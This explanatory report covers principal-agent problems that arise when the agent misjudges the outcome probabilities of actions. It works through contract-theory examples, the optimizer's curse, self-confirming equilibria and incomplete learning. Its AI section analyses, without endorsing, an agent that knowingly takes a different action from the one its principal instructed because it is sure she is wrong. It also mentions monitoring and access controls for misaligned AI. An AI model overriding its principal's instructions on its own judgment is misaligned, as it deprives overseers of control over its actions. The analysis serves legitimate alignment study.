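# When principal and agent differ over the true outcome distributions of actions: how it causes misalignment and how the principal can respond

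## What is the knowledge gap between principal and agent?

The knowledge gap is the difference between what a principal and an agent believe about the likely results of each available action. A principal is someone who leaves a decision to another party, the agent, as an employer does with an employee, a bank with a borrower, or a landlord with a tenant. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem, mostly out of concern that the agent may pursue its own interests at the principal's expense. A knowledge gap can cause problems even when both want the same thing, because an agent that is wrong about the likely results can choose badly while doing its best.

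### The basic terms

A car owner with a slipping clutch delegates the decision about how to repair it to a garage. She is the principal and the garage is the agent. The garage can take one of two actions, each with a cost: adjust the old clutch or fit a new one. The outcome of either action is uncertain. Suppose an adjusted clutch has a 60 per cent chance of lasting the year and a new one has a 95 per cent chance. Those probabilities, one set for each action, are the outcome distributions.

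The owner's objective is the value she puts on outcomes and costs, such as how much a year without breakdowns is worth to her against the size of the bill. The probability of a breakdown is not part of that objective. It enters only in the expected value of an action, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, minus the cost. Suppose a clutch that lasts is worth 1,000 to her and one that fails is worth nothing. A new clutch at 400 has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000 − 400 = 550, and an adjustment at 100 has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500, so she should slightly prefer the new clutch. If the adjustment had a 70 per cent chance of lasting, its expected value would be 600 and she should prefer it instead, even though her objective is the same.

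The garage may not know the probabilities. Suppose it has started buying clutches from a new supplier and thinks they are equally likely to be sound, with 10 per cent failing within a year, or poor, with 50 per cent failing. These even odds are its prior, the probabilities it holds before it sees any evidence. Then the first clutch fails within a year. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of a failure under that possibility, which gives 0.25 for "poor" and 0.05 for "sound", and rescales the results to add up to one. The garage's revised probability of "poor", called its posterior, is 5/6. If the prior gives the truth zero probability, the posterior will too, however much evidence the garage sees. Economists call such a prior misspecified.

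The principal often sees the outcome but not the action behind it. CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information* gives the example of an insurance company that cannot tell whether a car was stolen because the owner left it unlocked or because an expert thief happened to pick it. This is called hidden action, or moral hazard. The usual response is a contract, here meaning a rule fixed in advance that sets a payment for each outcome. For example, a brand that hires a social media influencer could pay a flat fee, or pay by the number of views or the number of purchases that follow.

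Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, fit these pieces together in a small example. The agent has three actions:

- Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and earns the principal nothing.
- A middling effort costs 1 and earns her either 1 or 7, with equal probability.
- A high effort costs 2 and earns her 7 with probability 5/6, and otherwise 1.

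The agent wants to maximize its expected payment minus its cost, and the principal wants to maximize her expected reward minus what she pays. Suppose she offers 1 for the lower result and 3 for the higher. The agent expects to net 1 from the middling effort and only 2/3 from the high one, so it chooses the middling effort, which leaves her with 2. If she pays 3 for the higher result and nothing for the lower, the agent expects to net 1/2 from either effort. By convention, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so it chooses the high effort and she keeps 3.5, the most any contract can leave her. The less generous contract gets her more effort because the payment she dropped had mainly rewarded the middling effort.

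### The assumption of shared beliefs

The calculations above all use the same probabilities for both parties. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, state that the classic model of contract design assumes the outcome distribution of every action is common knowledge, meaning that each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Suppose the agent in the example believes that high effort gives the higher result with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 5/6. Under the contract that pays 3 for the higher result, the agent now expects to gain 0.4 from high effort and 0.5 from middling effort. It switches to middling effort, and the principal's expected gain drops from 3.5 to 2.5. A somewhat larger payment would make the agent choose high effort again, but the principal has to know about the agent's doubt to set the right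 amount. Dütting and colleagues consider it a drawback of optimal contracts that they require perfect knowledge of distributions and costs and are sensitive to small changes in either.

Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), one of the founding papers of the field, makes the assumption explicit. In its model, the agent chooses an action *a*, interpreted as effort, which combines with a random state of the world *θ* to produce a payoff *x*(*a*, *θ*). In section 2, both parties agree on the probability distribution of *θ*, and the agent acts before *θ* is known. They therefore also agree on the distribution of payoffs that each level of effort produces. Holmstrom's example is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, the machine will run before it breaks down. The owner cannot watch the repairs, but she knows as well as the repairman does what a given effort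 achieves. She can also work out how hard a rational repairman will try under any pay scheme she offers. Holmstrom acknowledges in a footnote that this is odd, because his optimal scheme pays the agent as though the principal were inferring effort from results, when strictly speaking she can already deduce the effort from the model.

Holmstrom keeps these "homogeneous beliefs" until section 6, where he relaxes them only by letting the agent know more than the principal. After the pay rule is fixed and before the agent acts, the agent receives a private signal about *θ*, which tells it something about how difficult the task will be. The repairman, for example, might open the machine and find it more worn than usual. The principal does not see the signal, but both parties still agree on how probable each signal is and on what payoffs to expect after it, so the agent can never be mistaken. Holmstrom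 finds that his results hold in much the same form when the agent is better informed, but this does not show that they hold when the agent is misinformed.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, grants that assuming shared beliefs keeps the theory simple, which has helped economists work out its principles. But he doubts that real principals and agents share the same beliefs. If the principal never sees the agent's actions, it is not obvious how the two would have come to agree on what those actions lead to. The standard theory of rational choice, which goes back to Leonard Savage in 1954, also treats probabilities as personal. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, made the same point three decades earlier. Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person, and Morris asked why economists had let people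 differ freely in their utilities but hardly ever in their probabilities.

Rosenthal's remark about hidden actions also applies to any principal who claims to know the true outcome distributions. She needs a source for this knowledge, such as years of doing the job herself or records of earlier agents whose actions she observed.

### Who is wrong?

Without shared beliefs, there are three situations to keep apart.

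**The principal knows the true outcome distributions and the agent does not.** A chain with sales records from hundreds of shops may know how a new layout affects revenue, while the manager of its newest branch can only guess. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, study this situation in a Markov decision process, a task with many steps where each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities. The principal knows the true probabilities, so the knowledge gap is the agent's error. The agent uses its own probabilities, which may be wrong, to weigh the payments on offer against its costs, but the true ones determine what happens. They note that earlier work on contracts in such processes gave both parties the same model.

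**The agent knows more than the principal**, as a plumber usually knows more about plumbing than the householder who hired them. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025), for example, only the agent knows the outcome distributions and the costs. When such an agent departs from the principal's wishes, it may have good reason to, and correcting it could do harm.

**The principal and agent hold different beliefs, and neither is assumed to be right.** A restaurant owner and her chef may each be sure that a different menu will fill the restaurant, because their earlier jobs were in different towns. In *Moral Hazard with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Dumav, Khan and Rigotti (2021) assign two probability distributions to every action, one for each party's beliefs, and attribute the difference to different experience or conflicting sources. If the two distributions are the same for every action, the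 model reduces to the standard one. The model does not include the true distribution, so it leaves open whether either party is right.

From here on, this report mainly considers the case where the principal knows the true outcome distributions and the agent does not. This is the simplest of the three cases to analyse, because there is a fact about which action is best and a definite loss if the agent doesn't choose it. It is also the easiest to claim wrongly, because a principal who is sure of her figures would feel just as sure if she and the agent were both mistaken. She cannot tell which case she is in from her confidence alone.

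The principal may also be unsure what the agent believes, which is a separate question from who is right. Dumav and colleagues assume that both parties' beliefs are common knowledge, so the two agree to disagree. In the model of Yılmaz and colleagues, the principal starts with a finite list of models the agent might hold and narrows it by observing the agent's actions. Rosenthal's principal knows only a broad set of plausible beliefs and looks for the contract with the best worst case over that set.

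### Beliefs about outcomes and beliefs about wishes

A passenger asks a taxi driver to take her to the station. The driver takes the ring road, gets stuck in traffic, and she misses her train. The driver may have wrongly expected the ring road to be clear. This false belief about outcomes is a knowledge gap. Or the driver may have wanted a longer fare, in which case the two had different objectives. Or the driver may have thought she cared more about a smooth ride than a quick one, which is a mistake about her objective. The passenger can't tell from the route which explanation is right, but an accurate traffic report would have changed the route only in the first case.

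LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly distinguishes misaligned objectives from misaligned information. He argues that in the economic setting, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, since an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still act against her wishes when the two have different information. Most of the asymmetries he lists are things the principal cannot observe or cannot prove to a court, so his examples tend to involve a better-informed agent, but the argument applies equally to a misinformed one.

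*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) isolates the gap about outcomes by analysing two players who have the same reward function and may disagree only about how likely each outcome of their actions is. Because their rewards are identical, any problem between them cannot come from a conflict of interest.

### The two-action example

An agent must choose between two ways of doing a job, A and B. Success is worth 100, failure is worth nothing, and A costs 10 more than B. The principal and agent both use these values, so they have the same objective.

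| Action | True probability of success | What the agent believes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 with probability 5/12, or 0.2 with probability 7/12 | 10 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The principal knows the true probabilities. The agent is right about B, perhaps because B is the old method and everyone has seen it used. The agent is unsure about A. It assigns probability 5/12 to A succeeding 80 per cent of the time and 7/12 to A succeeding only 20 per cent of the time, so its average estimate for A is 5/12 × 0.8 + 7/12 × 0.2 = 0.45.

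The agent's prior gives the true value of 0.8 a probability of 5/12, so it is not misspecified, and the right evidence could raise that probability. The agent also correctly believes that A is more likely to succeed than B, but it puts the difference at 0.05 when the true difference is 0.4, and 0.05 is too small to justify A's extra cost.

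## How can an agent with the right objective choose the wrong action?

An agent that shares the principal's objective will still choose a worse action if its errors about outcomes lead it to rank that action highest. In the two-action example, action A is truly worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and action B is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. The agent values B correctly, but its average estimate of A's chance of success is 0.45, so it values A at only 35. It therefore chooses B, which is worth 30 less to the principal than A.

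The agent estimates that switching to A would have left the principal 5 worse off. If she insists on A without giving a reason, the agent will conclude that she is mistaken. The agent won't be disappointed by B either, because B succeeds 40 per cent of the time, as the agent expected.

### When does an error matter?

The agent takes A whenever its estimate *p* of A's chance of success is above 0.5, because 100*p* − 10 is then greater than 40.

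| Agent's estimate for A | Value it gives A | Action it takes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | B | 30 |
| 0.45 | 35 | B | 30 |
| 0.49 | 39 | B | 30 |
| 0.51 | 41 | A | 0 |
| 0.80 | 70 | A | 0 |
| 1.00 | 90 | A | 0 |

An estimate of 0.51 is off by 0.29 but does no harm. An estimate of 0.49 is only slightly less accurate, yet it leads to a loss of 30, the same loss as an estimate of 0.05. Overestimating A is harmless here because A is the better action.

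The threshold of 0.5 depends on the actions' costs as well as on the agent's beliefs. If A cost only 4 more than B, the agent would value it at 41 and take it, even with the same mistaken beliefs. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the agent distrusts all success figures and lowers both by 0.3, giving A a 0.5 chance of success and B a 0.1 chance. It then values them at 40 and 10 and correctly takes A, although it is now wrong about both. With more than two actions, the agent only needs to rank the best one first, so it loses nothing by confusing the third-best with the fourth-best.

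For a single decision, only the agent's average estimate matters, so an agent certain of 0.45 would make the same choice. The agent currently gives the true figure of 0.8 a probability of 5/12. Once that probability rises above 1/2, its average estimate passes 0.5 and it chooses correctly, so it doesn't need to become very confident in A.

### How much can a mistaken agent lose?

Confusing two actions of nearly equal value does little harm. For an agent to choose an action whose true value is 30 below that of the best one, it must have misjudged the difference between them by at least 30. The loss therefore can't exceed the agent's error about that difference, however many actions are available.

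Let *V* be the true value of an action and *W* the value that the agent gives it. The loss is *V*(best) − *V*(chosen), where "best" is the truly best action. Adding and subtracting the agent's own values splits the loss into three parts:

*V*(best) − *V*(chosen) = [*V*(best) − *W*(best)] + [*W*(best) − *W*(chosen)] + [*W*(chosen) − *V*(chosen)]

The middle part is never positive, because the agent would not have chosen an action that it valued below another. Dropping it gives

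loss ≤ [*V*(best) − *W*(best)] + [*W*(chosen) − *V*(chosen)]

The first bracket is how much the agent underestimates the best action, and the second is how much it overestimates the one it chose. In the two-action example, these are 70 − 35 = 35 and 40 − 40 = 0, so the limit is 35. The actual loss is 30, which is lower by 5, the margin by which the agent prefers B.

If the agent's estimate of each action's value is within *e* of the truth, the action it chooses is worth at most 2*e* less than the best one. The loss can be that large. Suppose two actions are truly worth 60 and 40, and the agent undervalues the first by 10 and overvalues the second by 10. It then values both at 50, and loses 20 if it picks the second. But if the best action is worth over 2*e* more than every other, the agent will always choose it. For example, when the best action is worth 30 more than any other, an agent whose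 estimates are all within 14 of the truth will always choose correctly.

A principal may have some idea how far off the agent's probabilities are before she has worked out what the errors do to its values. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is also the share of the total probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share of the probability changes the expected value most when all of it goes from the best outcome to the worst, so

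error in value ≤ distance × (value of best outcome − value of worst outcome)

For A, the distance is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 and the outcomes differ by 100, which gives a limit of 35. The agent's error is also 35, because the error always equals the limit when there are only two outcomes.

With more outcomes, the error can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose a courier is sure that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday morning, but it is certain to arrive that afternoon. The distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible, but the mistake makes no difference to a recipient who is out all day. A small distance can also go with a large error if one of the outcomes is very bad. If an agent overlooks a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire costing 1,000,000, its distribution is only 0.001 away from the true one, but it overvalues the action by 1,000.

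Small errors also build up in tasks with many steps. Suppose a job succeeds only if ten steps in a row succeed. Each step has a 0.99 probability of success, but the agent thinks it is 0.95. The agent then puts the chance of finishing the job at about 60 per cent, when the true chance is about 90 per cent.

### The optimizer's curse

In the two-action example, the error comes entirely from undervaluing the best action. The other bracket in the limit, which measures how much the agent overvalues the chosen action, tends to be positive even for an agent whose estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how this happens to decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. That option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so its true value tends to fall short of the estimate.

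In the simplest case, an analyst chooses between two options of equal true value by picking the one with the higher estimate. Each estimate is independently 20 too high or 20 too low with equal probability, so there are four equally likely combinations. In three of them at least one estimate is too high, so she picks an option that she overestimates by 20. In the fourth both are too low, and she underestimates her choice by 20. On average she overestimates her choice by (20 + 20 + 20 − 20)/4 = 10, although each estimate on its own is unbiased.

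The effect grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value whose estimates have normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the estimates share errors, as they might if several plans for an oil field rely on the same guess at how much oil is there. If the estimates for two options always have the same error, the expected disappointment is zero.

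Disappointment also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values, and their *Correction* (2007) fixes an error that had made the disappointment look too small. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and her expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations; the original paper reported 0.22. With a spacing of three standard deviations, she picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and her expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

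Disappointment is different from loss. When all the options are equally good, the analyst is disappointed but could not have done any better. The statistician Andrew Gelman's 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, similarly says that the decisions need not be bad, but a naive estimate of their results is too optimistic. Ben-Haim's proof that the expected disappointment is never negative uses the same inequality as the limit on the loss. If the estimates are unbiased, the error in valuing the truly best action averages out to zero, so the average loss can't exceed the average disappointment.

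The curse leads to bad decisions when the agent knows some options much better than others. Suppose an agent knows that the old method is worth 40. Each new method is truly worth 30, but the agent's estimate of it is equally likely to be 50 or 10. With one new method, the agent wrongly prefers it half the time. With five, at least one estimate will be 50 about 97 per cent of the time, so the agent will drop the old method that often and lose 10 each time. The mistake becomes more common because any one of the five estimates can be too high, even though each is as accurate as before.

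Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose the agent has learned that new methods are worth 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that its estimation errors have a standard deviation of 20. If the values and errors are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the estimate a weight of 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2 and the prior average a weight of 0.8. An estimate of 50 becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34, so the agent keeps the old method.

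An agent that chooses in this way should not expect to be disappointed, but Ben-Haim asks where it is supposed to get the probabilities. This matters because an agent with a bad prior can still choose the wrong action. In the two-action example, the agent rejects A because its prior for A is too pessimistic. Scepticism about untested options helps an agent avoid bad ones, but it also makes the agent more likely to miss a good one.

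The same effect can arise when a principal chooses between agents. When contractors bid for a job, the lowest bid often comes from someone who has underestimated the costs. This is the winner's curse, which Gelman notes has a similar mathematical structure. A principal who hires whoever promises the most for the money unintentionally selects for agents with mistaken beliefs.

### Is this misalignment?

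The agent in the two-action example shares the principal's objective but acts against it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use "misalignment" to describe AI systems acting against the wishes of the people they are meant to serve, but disagree about whether the word applies when the system shares those people's objective.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast AI with the human agents that economists study, who have desires of their own. In AI, they write, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". They mean information about what the principal wants, since they go on to say that if we could characterize the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine. Their explanation therefore doesn't cover the two-action example, where the agent already has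 the right objective, though the quoted words alone seem to fit it.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the number *θ* that determines it. The robot learns about *θ* by watching her. In one example, they make paperclips, each worth *θ* to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − *θ*. First she makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples, and the robot infers that *θ* is between 0 and 1/3. It acts on the average, 1/6, just as the agent in the two-action example acts on its average of 0.45. It values 90 staples at 90 × 5/6 = 75 and a mixed batch at 50, so it makes staples.

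The human has a reason to teach the robot because she will benefit from whatever it learns. If *θ* is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one item of each kind is worth 1, but she does better to make one of each. The robot then learns that she is close to indifferent and makes a mixed batch worth 50 instead of 90 staples worth 45.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that doing the task as well as possible in front of a robot is not always the best way to teach it.

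This teaching would not help a robot that was wrong about outcomes. Suppose *θ* is 0.1 and the robot knows it. Then 90 staples are worth 81 and a mixed batch is worth 50. If the robot wrongly believes that it can make only 50 staples in an all-staples run, it values that run at 45 and makes the mixed batch, which loses 31. Showing it more about the human's preferences wouldn't help, because it already knows them. This mistake can't happen in the original game, where *θ* is the only private information and both players know the probabilities of their actions' outcomes. For the same reason, a robot in that game would know that action A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and would take it. In the two-action example, the agent is programmed with the correct reward function but still chooses wrongly.

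Later work drops the assumption that the human and the machine understand the world the same way, but the human is usually the one with false beliefs. In the grid worlds of *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a person may overlook notches she would need to use to reach her favorite goal, and so head for another. A machine that assumes she understands the grid correctly will conclude that she prefers the goal she went to.

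*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) argues that research on value alignment has overlooked a basic cause of misalignment, which is that users have mistaken expectations of what a machine will do. In its example, a user asks a household robot for tea and gives it a plan that involves climbing a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot knows what she believes, it can work out what she expected the plan to achieve and look for another way to get her good tea. Her instructions need reinterpreting because the robot understands the task better than she does. But in the two-action example the principal's beliefs are correct, so an agent that reinterpreted her instructions using its own beliefs would make things worse.

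*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives a case closer to the two-action example. The principal picks a number, the agent tries to guess it, and both earn something only if the guess is right. The agent wants exactly what the principal wants but can still guess wrong. One could object that the agent is really ignorant of the principal's wishes, because she chose the number. The two-action example avoids this objection because A's chance of success doesn't depend on what she wants.

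LaCroix's 2026 paper on relative principals describes misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis covers how well the agent's formal objective captures the principal's goals, the information axis covers how far people can observe and verify what the system does, and the principals axis covers whose interests count. By his definition, a value alignment problem can arise when the objective is wrong or when the principal and agent have different information. The two-action example is a problem of the second kind, since the agent has the right objective but lacks something the principal knows.

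It fits LaCroix's account of the information axis less well, because that account is mostly about the principal's ignorance. In the two-action example, the principal might know everything about the agent, including exactly what it believes, and the agent would still take B. LaCroix comes closer to this example when he mentions systems that must learn by trial and error or that meet data unlike their training data. But the natural remedy for most of his cases is to make the agent more transparent, which in this example would give the principal information she already has.

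*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) would class the example as ordinary prediction error rather than misalignment, since it defines an AI as misaligned when its effective objective differs from the designer's. The paper separates the two because a system that merely predicts badly usually makes better decisions with richer data, apart from statistical problems such as overfitting, while a misaligned system may use the same data against the designer's objective. Medical records that help an aligned AI find the patients who need a treatment could help a misaligned one find the patients whom the treatment would harm. In the paper's model, the AI knows the true distribution, so it never makes a prediction error.

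The two-action example illustrates this distinction. If the principal gives the agent convincing records showing that A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the agent will switch to A and the loss will disappear. A different agent might already know the true probabilities but privately count A's extra cost as 50 because it dislikes the work. It would value A at 30 and also take B, and the records would not change its choice.

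The distinction between a false belief and a wrong objective is less clear when the belief is fixed. An agent whose prior rules out any success rate above 0.5 for A will keep choosing B however good the records are. An agent that always undervalues A by 35 makes the same choice as one with correct beliefs whose objective penalizes A by 35. If an agent's "effective objective" is whatever objective best explains its choices, then a fixed false belief could count as misalignment. Telling the two apart by observation is a separate problem.

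*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It divides an AI's errors into bias, the tendency to make the same wrong choice each time, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. It treats failures that are mostly bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and those that are mostly variance as more like industrial accidents. The agent in the two-action example takes B every time, so its error is all bias, yet it consistently pursues the right objective.

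### What turns on the word?

How people respond to a harmful action can depend on whether they classify it as misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. If the AI didn't know it would cause the harm, the paper calls it a mistake. Its example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. The paper recommends preventing mistakes through ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged deployment and keeping the system out of extremely high-stakes situations. For misalignment, it proposes training under better oversight, backed up by the kind of monitoring and access controls used for an untrusted insider.

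By this definition, the agent in the two-action example is making a mistake, as long as it doesn't know that the principal would want A. But suppose she has told it to use A, and it takes B anyway because it is sure that she is wrong about the probabilities. Its objective and its beliefs about A and B haven't changed, but it is now knowingly going against her intent. Shah and colleagues count some such cases as misalignment, including those where training has taught an AI system to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Whether they class an action as a mistake or as misalignment therefore depends on what the agent knows about her wishes as well as on what it believes about outcomes.

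It is simpler to call the action misaligned and say separately whether a false belief or a different objective caused it, since taking B fails the principal's objective either way. The principal needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy. If she thinks a mistaken agent is disloyal, she may punish it for a choice it made in good faith without correcting its false belief. She may also give a disloyal agent better information because she thinks it is mistaken, which would help it work against her.

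## Does experience correct the agent's beliefs?

Experience corrects a false belief only if it provides evidence against that belief, and an agent's own choices determine much of the evidence it gets. Suppose the agent in the two-action example faces the same choice every day. On the first day it values A at 35 and B at 40, so it takes B. B's success or failure gives it no evidence about A, so it holds the same beliefs the next day and takes B again. After a thousand days the principal has lost about 30,000, and the agent still puts A's chance of success at 0.45.

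### Actions the agent never tries

This agent is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action it currently thinks best. It never explores by trying an action to learn its outcome distribution. It avoids A because its estimate of A is too low, and only results from A could reveal that error.

Game theorists call a stable mistake of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it for games with several players. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise, since no player sees anything to contradict them. The two-action example has only one player, so the results of its actions take the place of the other players' moves. Taking B every day is a self-confirming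 equilibrium because B is the best choice given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are right about B.

Too much optimism about an action usually ends sooner than too much pessimism. If A really succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the agent thought the rate was probably 80 per cent, it would take A, see it fail four times out of five, and soon change its mind. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates the difference with two stories about economic policy.

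In one story, a ruler taxes the corn harvest heavily in wartime, collecting 4 units, and lightly in peacetime, collecting 1. An economist who studies these records advises her to charge the high tax every year. The peasants then stop planting, her revenue falls to zero, and she learns that the advice was wrong.

In the other, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total to the country and the investor under a monopoly, and would be worth 4 under competition. Occasionally one government refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's economists see that a country without monopolies gets nothing, while countries with them average 3.3, and conclude that monopolies are a good policy. If both countries refused at once, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and each country would get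 investment worth 4. The agency mistakes its data on one country refusing alone for data on both refusing, which it has never tried.

Fudenberg and Levine find that impatient decision makers can reject a good policy indefinitely, and that this hurts them more than trying a bad one. For patient decision makers, trying a bad policy can be the worse mistake.

An agent can also record its own results accurately and still misjudge the alternatives. *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (Schumacher and Thysen, 2022) gives the example of a marketer who makes cold calls. The calls inform customers about the product but damage the firm's reputation, and he overlooks the damage.

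Suppose that 80 per cent of customers know about the product if the marketer calls and 40 per cent if he doesn't. Customers who know about it buy with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.4, but calling damages the firm's reputation, which lowers both probabilities by 0.3. With calls, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42 per cent of customers buy. The marketer predicts this correctly because he sees it every day. To predict sales without calls, he applies the same buying rates to the smaller share of informed customers and gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. The true figure is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56 per cent, because the firm would regain its good reputation. He therefore keeps calling, and because his sales match his prediction, they don't correct his mistake.

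In Schumacher and Thysen's model, under a mild condition on how the agent simplifies the world, the agent has no reason to suspect from its results or its pay scheme that its beliefs are wrong. Schumacher and Thysen also cite a field study of Indian textile factories whose managers did not believe that basic practices such as inventory control raised productivity. The managers changed their minds only after extensive consulting and after the practices had worked.

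### Does patience help?

An agent that cares about later rounds has a reason to try A even though it expects to earn 40 − 35 = 5 less than from B in that round. It thinks A will succeed with probability 0.45. If A succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher success rate from 5/12 to 20/27. The agent's estimate of A's chance of success then rises to about 0.64, which makes A worth about 54.4, or 14.4 more than B. If A fails, the estimate drops to about 0.29 and the agent can go back to B. Trying A therefore adds an expected 0.45 × 14.4, or about 6.5, in each later round, so even one later round is enough to make up for the loss of 5.

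The agent may care less about the future than the present. Suppose it gives each round a fixed fraction of the previous round's weight. If the fraction is 1/2, all later rounds together weigh as much as the present one (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1), and trying A is still worthwhile. If the fraction is below about 0.42, the agent never tries A.

A patient agent can still end up with B through bad luck. Each success of A multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 4, and each failure divides them by 4, so the agent's belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of successes and failures. Its best plan is to keep taking A until failures outnumber successes by some number *k*, and then return to B for good. Since A truly succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the probability that this ever happens is (0.2/0.8)^*k*, or 1/4^*k*.

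| Weight on each round, relative to the one before | Lead of failures at which the agent gives up | Probability of wrongly giving up A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | never tries A | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1/64 |

Economists call this incomplete learning. The classic treatment is *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), in which a seller chooses between prices without knowing the demand at each. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player doesn't know. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy, with an endless future but discounted profits, may never find out which price is best. This can happen without any error in reasoning, because after enough bad luck with a price, trying it again costs more than the seller can expect to gain, given what the seller knows.

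Patience can also fail to correct false beliefs when several people's choices interact. According to Fudenberg and Levine, patient players experiment a lot in the situations they regularly reach, so they learn what happens one step away from their usual play. They can still hold false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away.

The calculation for A also assumes that the agent is unsure of A's success rate. An agent certain that the rate was 0.45 would still value A at 35, but it would expect to learn nothing from a trial, so it would never try A, however patient it was.

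### When the agent has ruled out the truth

Suppose the agent thinks that A's success rate must be either 0.3 or 0.45. Its prior is misspecified because it assigns no probability to the true rate of 0.8. Suppose also that the principal makes the agent take A a hundred times, and A succeeds 80 times. This record is about a trillion times as likely under a rate of 0.45 as under a rate of 0.3, since (0.45/0.3)^80 × (0.55/0.7)^20 ≈ 10^12. The agent becomes almost certain that the rate is 0.45, so it values A at 35 and goes back to B.

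The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a belief fits the truth. If outcome *y* has true probability *p*(*y*) and the agent gives it probability *q*(*y*), the divergence is

*D* = sum over all outcomes of *p*(*y*) × ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the agent's two possible beliefs about A, it is

- for 0.45: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.55) ≈ 0.26
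- for 0.3: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53

On average, each trial of A adds the difference, about 0.276, to the log odds in favour of 0.45. A hundred trials add about 27.6, which multiplies the odds by e^27.6, or about a trillion. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) use the same reasoning in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* to show that a Bayesian agent's beliefs concentrate on whichever possibilities have the smallest divergence from the truth. These are not always the nearest numerically. If the true rate is 0.1, an agent choosing between 0.01 and 0.2 will settle on 0.2, although 0.01 is slightly nearer.

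Suppose an agent sees 80 successes in 100 attempts and concludes that the success rate is 0.45. At that rate, a record this good would occur less than once in a hundred billion sets of 100 attempts. A statistician would take this as a sign that one of her assumptions was wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities the agent started with, so an agent that does nothing except apply the rule never adds a new one. The prediction that the error will last forever therefore applies only to agents that never question their list of possibilities, and people sometimes do question theirs.

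Experience is less likely to correct a false belief that seems to fit what the agent sees. Esponda and Pouzo discuss an instructor who praises or criticizes students after each performance. Each performance is independent of the one before and of what he says. But he believes that students will do as well next time as they did this time, apart from chance and the effect of his words. If he criticizes everyone who did worse than average, those students improve next time by about 0.8 standard deviations, only because their bad luck doesn't carry over. The students he praises do worse by the same amount. He concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and he starts to criticize even some of the students who did better than average. He has tried both actions many times, so more exploration wouldn't correct his belief.

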